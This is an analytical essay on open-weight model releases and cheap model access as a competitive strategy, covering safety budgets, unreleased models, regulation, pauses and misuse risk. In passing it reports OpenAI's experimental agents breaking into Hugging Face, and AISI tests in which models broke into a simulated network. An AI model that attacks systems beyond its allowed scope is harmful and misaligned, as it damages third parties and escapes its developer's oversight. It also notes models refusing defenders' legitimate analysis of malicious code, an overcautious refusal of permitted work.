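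### Safety budgets and unreleased models

A free model can take away most of a company's income without reducing what the company would gain from a better model. A manager would then keep the training run and look for savings elsewhere, and safety research that attracts no customers would be an obvious candidate. The next model would come out on the same date, with less safety work.

Some safety work pays for itself because businesses won't buy a model that ignores its instructions, but research on the risks of future models doesn't attract customers in this way. So far, price competition hasn't stopped companies from taking expensive precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training for safety reasons in August 2026, a few weeks after K3 came out. But Anthropic's gross margin was still about 85 per cent that quarter, so the pauses are weak evidence of what a company with thin margins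 would do.

The strategy also reduces income first for developers with no other business, such as Anthropic. No developer has pushed harder for regulation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A price collapse could therefore weaken the company that lobbies most for safety rules while its richer competitors survive. How much that matters depends on how careful Anthropic is. When the White House raised a security flaw in its models in the summer, Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

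A company could also respond to low prices by keeping its best model for its own staff. Suppose a company has finished a $100 model, and keeping it secret is worth $5 billion a year because the company's researchers can use it while followers cannot train on its answers. If the free model is worth $60, selling the new model instead of the old one adds $7.3 billion a year, so the company sells it. If the free model is worth $90, selling the new model adds only $3.65 billion, so the company keeps it secret.

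If low prices led companies to keep their best models unreleased, outsiders would know less about the most capable AI. AISI gets access to many models before they launch, but that arrangement may not cover a model with no launch date. Unreleased models can still do harm outside the company, as OpenAI's experimental agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would make developers report on risks from models they use internally, according to Mowshowitz. The effect of low prices on secrecy is only a prediction so far, and OpenAI gave a safety reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

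### Rules and pauses

Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows why published models are hard to regulate. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in a crisis or face fines of up to about $20 million a day. Nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the bill covers only models hosted by a company. Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes.

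Published weights would also make an agreed pause harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for the huge data centres that frontier training needs. But in the earlier example, a follower that started from a free $90 model could build a $100 model for $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and a smaller project is easier to hide. Alexander is less worried, because people who download today's models can use them but can't improve on them the way a frontier developer can. That is true of hobbyists, but some governments and large companies have enough chips to improve on them.

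People can also make a model more dangerous without training it. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software that lets a model open files, run code and act by itself. Hall reports her view in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, along with that of Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor. He doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep powerful models from malicious users, who could get them elsewhere. If he is right, a pause would have to include China to work. Even then, it would not stop people from building better harnesses for the models they already had.

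The strategy could either increase or reduce political support for slowing AI development. A company that expects little profit from its next model gives up less by agreeing to a pause. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. But businesses that run on free models have a reason to oppose any rule that might take away the next one, and the July industry letter showed how quickly they can organise.

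### What open weights do for safety

Researchers who have a model's weights can trace how it reaches an answer, retrain it to see what changes, or study a version that never refuses. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Greenblatt counted such research as a main benefit of publishing weights, but a commenter on his post found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 or V3. The researchers mostly used small models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Another reply mentioned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and predicted that researchers would move to somewhat bigger ones.

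If the commenter was right, a developer can provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which take little income from the leading developers. It could also let researchers examine a large model without publishing its weights. Greenblatt thought that better access of this kind would make open weights much less valuable for safety. Mowshowitz also favours such access, but warns against sending out copies of the weights, as Meta did with its first Llama model, which leaked.

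Open weights also help people who are under attack. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Closed developers could avoid such refusals by giving trusted defenders wider access, and some already do. Foerster finds that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting this access.

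Supporters of openness worry at least as much about who controls AI. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies. If the weights were published, these users could choose another host or run the model themselves, and nobody could withdraw it. But few of them could afford to train the next model, so the companies that can would keep much of their power.

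Publishing a dangerous model could even leave people less free. Mowshowitz expects that if anyone could use a published model to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to watch everybody, because they could no longer control the model. This is a serious argument against publishing the most capable models, but a weak one against publishing a model that helps people write software and cannot do much harm.

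Finally, open models can show the public what AI can do. Epoch AI was able to demonstrate its Firefox attack with GLM-5.3, whereas a closed model with strong safeguards might have refused to help. Greenblatt thought greater awareness could also reduce other dangers, such as a group using AI to stage a coup. But the clearest warnings of 2026 came from closed developers, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so wider access to closed models would warn people sooner.

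### Safety warnings and commercial interests

On 27 July 2026 Anthropic responded to accusations that it wanted to ban open weights in order to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American developers from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. Anthropic asked for three other measures:

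- tighter controls on the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the July industry letter but doubted its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. The letter's signatories, including Microsoft, argue that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses when they can examine it. They also consider it dangerous to depend on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders do not notice.

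Alexander found Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mandatory tests could have much the same effect as a ban on publishing the most capable models. If a closed model failed, its developer could add safeguards and monitor its customers, but the developer of an open model would have fewer options because users can remove many of its safeguards. Amodei wants testing to determine how much extra risk open models pose, and mentions research into safer ways of training them.

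The charge of self-interest is reasonable. Controls on chips and distillation would hurt Anthropic's competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but notes that restricting access may favour large AI companies. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects that the leaders of closed developers criticise open competitors as inherently risky. However, Anthropic opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected it most directly, and its proposed tests would apply to its own models. Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, signed the letter.

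Anthropic's critics have interests too. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models, and academics such as Artzi need open models for their research. Artzi, a Cornell professor, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. Readers can at least judge whether safeguards survive a model's publication without relying on Anthropic. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking, and Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledge the general problem.

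Safety researchers disagree about what to do. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, recommended keeping some future models closed, at least at first, and finding other ways to share them. Greenblatt thinks it would be a mistake for people worried about takeover to fight over models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. According to Alexander, most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral.

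Some supporters of openness do not oppose testing. AI Frontiers would accept independent evaluations before release if they proved necessary, but supports restrictions only where there is strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It argued in August 2025 that such evidence was thin. The 2026 results have made that position harder to defend for hacking.

### Comparing the forms

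A developer using the strategy could publish its best model, publish an older one, or keep its best model closed and sell access cheaply.

| | Current-best weights | Older weights | Cheap closed access with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' gain from training a better model | Falls most | Hardly changes | Falls while the low price lasts |
| Misuse | Highest risk, permanent | Lower risk, permanent | Depends on safeguards, which the developer can improve |
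| Safety research | Full access to a frontier model | Full access to a weaker model | Little, unless the developer allows it |
| Concentration of power | Spreads the use of the best AI | Spreads the use of weaker AI | Strengthens the developer that cuts its price |
| Regulation and pauses | Much harder to enforce | Somewhat harder to enforce | Easier to enforce |

Older weights are the least risky to publish, but they do little to discourage frontier training, because a free model lowers the return on training only once it is better than the model on sale. A developer using this strategy would therefore have to publish something close to the best model in the world, whose abilities outsiders have had the least time to study.

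If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, for example, rivals would find it much harder to charge for a better model, but an attacker would have the version without safeguards. AISI tested that version on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the one K3 attacked and no way in left on purpose. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 needed just over five hours.

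Astra's weights would put less pressure on prices with each new closed model, but they would become less useful to criminals only as defenders repaired the flaws that Astra can find. Better harnesses could make them more useful to criminals again.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by removing dangerous material from the training data. Greenblatt guessed that leaving out the relevant virology, or removing that knowledge from the model after training, might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. Most business customers would not notice. Filtering would reduce the risk of hacking much less, because finding flaws in software is similar to the programming work that customers pay for most.

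Cheap closed access would have a similar effect on rivals' prices without giving anyone the weights. It would also make little difference to attackers' budgets. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so criminals can already afford the full price. The safeguards and the developer's power to close their accounts hold them back. Both are imperfect, since resellers ran thousands of fake accounts on Claude, and free accounts would be harder to police because they leave no payment records. But the developer could repair a weak safeguard the next day, which it could not do for weights that people had already downloaded.

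Besides covering the losses, the developer would need to keep its safeguards strict while trying to attract as many customers as possible. Security firms and biologists whose legitimate requests it refused would still be willing to pay for a competitor's model.
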